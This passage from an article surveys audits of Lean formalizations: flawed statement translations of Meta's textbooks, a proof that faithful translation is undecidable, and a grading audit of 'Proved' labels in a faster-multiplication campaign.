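Mistranslated statements are a more serious problem than mistranslated proofs. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of that book's target statements had been formalized. McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error, so the valid Lean proofs gave no support to the textbook's theorems.

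### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients. It defines N₀ as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N₀ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, the textbook's N₀ doesn't exist, and a faithful translator, by their definition, must refuse to translate the passage.

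Lean doesn't force a translator to refuse. The translator can define N₀ with `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the set is empty. N₀ is then 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the identity.

To see why no program can always decide whether to refuse:

1. Take any computer program P. A theorem that grew out of Hilbert's tenth problem provides a polynomial q such that q(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when P eventually stops on input n.
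2. For this polynomial, N₀ exists exactly when P runs forever on at least one input.
3. A perfect translator could therefore tell, for every program, whether it stops on all inputs.
4. No algorithm can do this, even if it has access to an oracle that always answers correctly whether a given program stops on a given input.

The problem is thus harder than the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Bastounis and colleagues construct even harder versions, with no upper limit on the difficulty, by alternating more "for every" and "there is" conditions.

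The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns a translator that must give a definite answer for every possible text, and human translators face the same limit. A translator could also state that *if* N₀ exists, then the identity holds. A reviewer would then see that the existence of N₀ is still an open question, which a default value would hide. The theorem also has no bearing on the two mismatches in OpenAI's proof, which people found by comparing the Lean code with the paper.

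### Ten missions on faster multiplication

The third audit looked at the label "Proved". In October 2026, OpenAI published methods for multiplying two n-digit numbers slightly faster than n log n steps, which many had thought was the limit. A campaign on a collaborative platform called Prove2Me set out to formalize these methods and improve on them. Each of its ten missions has a target of the form

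time ≤ constant · n · (log n)^(1 − κ), for all large enough n

where a larger κ means faster multiplication. Mickus and Petkevičius audited the missions as they stood on 15 November, using their grading scheme, ProofVMM. It gives each claim two scores. The technical level measures how complete the proof is:

| Technical level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | An argument in ordinary language |
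| 1 | A Lean statement that compiles, but whose proof contains `sorry` or relies on an added axiom |
| 2 | A complete proof that depends on unfinished lemmas or on native evaluation |
| 3 | Complete proofs throughout, with only the standard axioms |
| 4 | A version that meets Mathlib's standards and has passed its human review |

The credited level starts from the technical level and falls if the statement doesn't match the source claim. A special case can get at most 2. A statement that is weaker than the source claim or can't be compared with it gets 0. Variant A would have a technical level of 1 because of its axiom. Variants B, C and D would have a technical level of 3 and a credited level of 0, though variant D could get a credited level of 2 if its author recorded it as a special case. Mickus and Petkevičius would give the Riemann proof a technical level and a credited level of 3.

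| Missions | κ | Label | Technical | Credited | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI constructions | 2⁻¹⁸², 2⁻¹⁵⁴, 2⁻¹²⁹ | Proved | 3 | 3 | Full claim established |
| Round 6 and PR #62 | 3.67 × 10⁻⁵, 5.10 × 10⁻⁵ | Proved | 3 | 2 | Proofs cover only fixed numbers or finite tables |
| Rounds 7 and 8 | 6.40 × 10⁻⁵, 1.26 × 10⁻⁴ | Open | 2 | 2 | One shared lemma unfinished |
| Three conditional proposals | 3.29 × 10⁻³ to 3.64 × 10⁻³ | Open | 1 or 2 | 0 | Targets leave out the proposals' assumptions |

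Five missions were marked "Proved", but only three established the full claim. The other two narrowed the claim, as variant D does. The largest κ with a full proof was 2⁻¹²⁹, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹. A reader who trusted the labels would have thought a value more than 10³⁴ times larger had been proved.

The three conditional proposals have the opposite problem. Each depends on five unproved assumptions, but its target on the platform states the bound without conditions. A proof of the target would establish more than the proposal claims, so the mismatch doesn't help a prover cheat. But a reader might think only the formalization remains, when the five assumptions also need proofs. If a prover added them as axioms, an axiom audit would reveal it. Mickus and Petkevičius recommend writing such conditions into the target from the start.

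Counting proved lemmas was misleading too. Across the campaign, 254 of 289 entries (88%) were marked as proved. Mickus also spent two days working with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one of the conditional targets. The model produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted without extra axioms, but none of them brought the target closer to a proof. Two were about the wrong object, because the model had treated 1,152 as the number of input vectors, when it was the number of coefficients of a polynomial. In another place, 12^(1/7) became 1, because Lean treated 1/7 as division of natural numbers and rounded the exponent down to 0.

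The audit has weaknesses. Only one person judged whether the statements were faithful, and the auditors relied on the platform's server for the proofs instead of recompiling them. They also nearly recorded a false pass, because a query that returned only the first 100 entries missed the unfinished lemma in Rounds 7 and 8 and made both missions look complete.

### The three audits compared

| | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes | Faster multiplication |
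|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Sutherland, Rubinstein, Schiller, and the Lean and Mathlib communities | Bastounis and colleagues | Mickus and Petkevičius |
| What they compared | The final theorem with Mathlib's statement, and the proof with the rules of Lean's logic | Lemmas in the Lean code with lemmas in the paper | "Proved" labels with the statements behind them |
| What they found | The theorem is exactly Mathlib's, with no added axioms or hypotheses | The Lean theorem stands, but at least two lemmas differ from the paper | Three of five "Proved" missions establish the full claim |
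| Vacuous success ruled out | Contradictory and question-begging assumptions, provided the definitions are right | None directly; the independent statement and the kernel protect the final theorem | Added axioms and hypotheses in the three full proofs, if the platform's checks are sound |
| What still needs a person | Reading the definitions, especially for the Dirichlet L-functions | Reviewing the written proof | A second reviewer for the statements, and recompiling the proofs |
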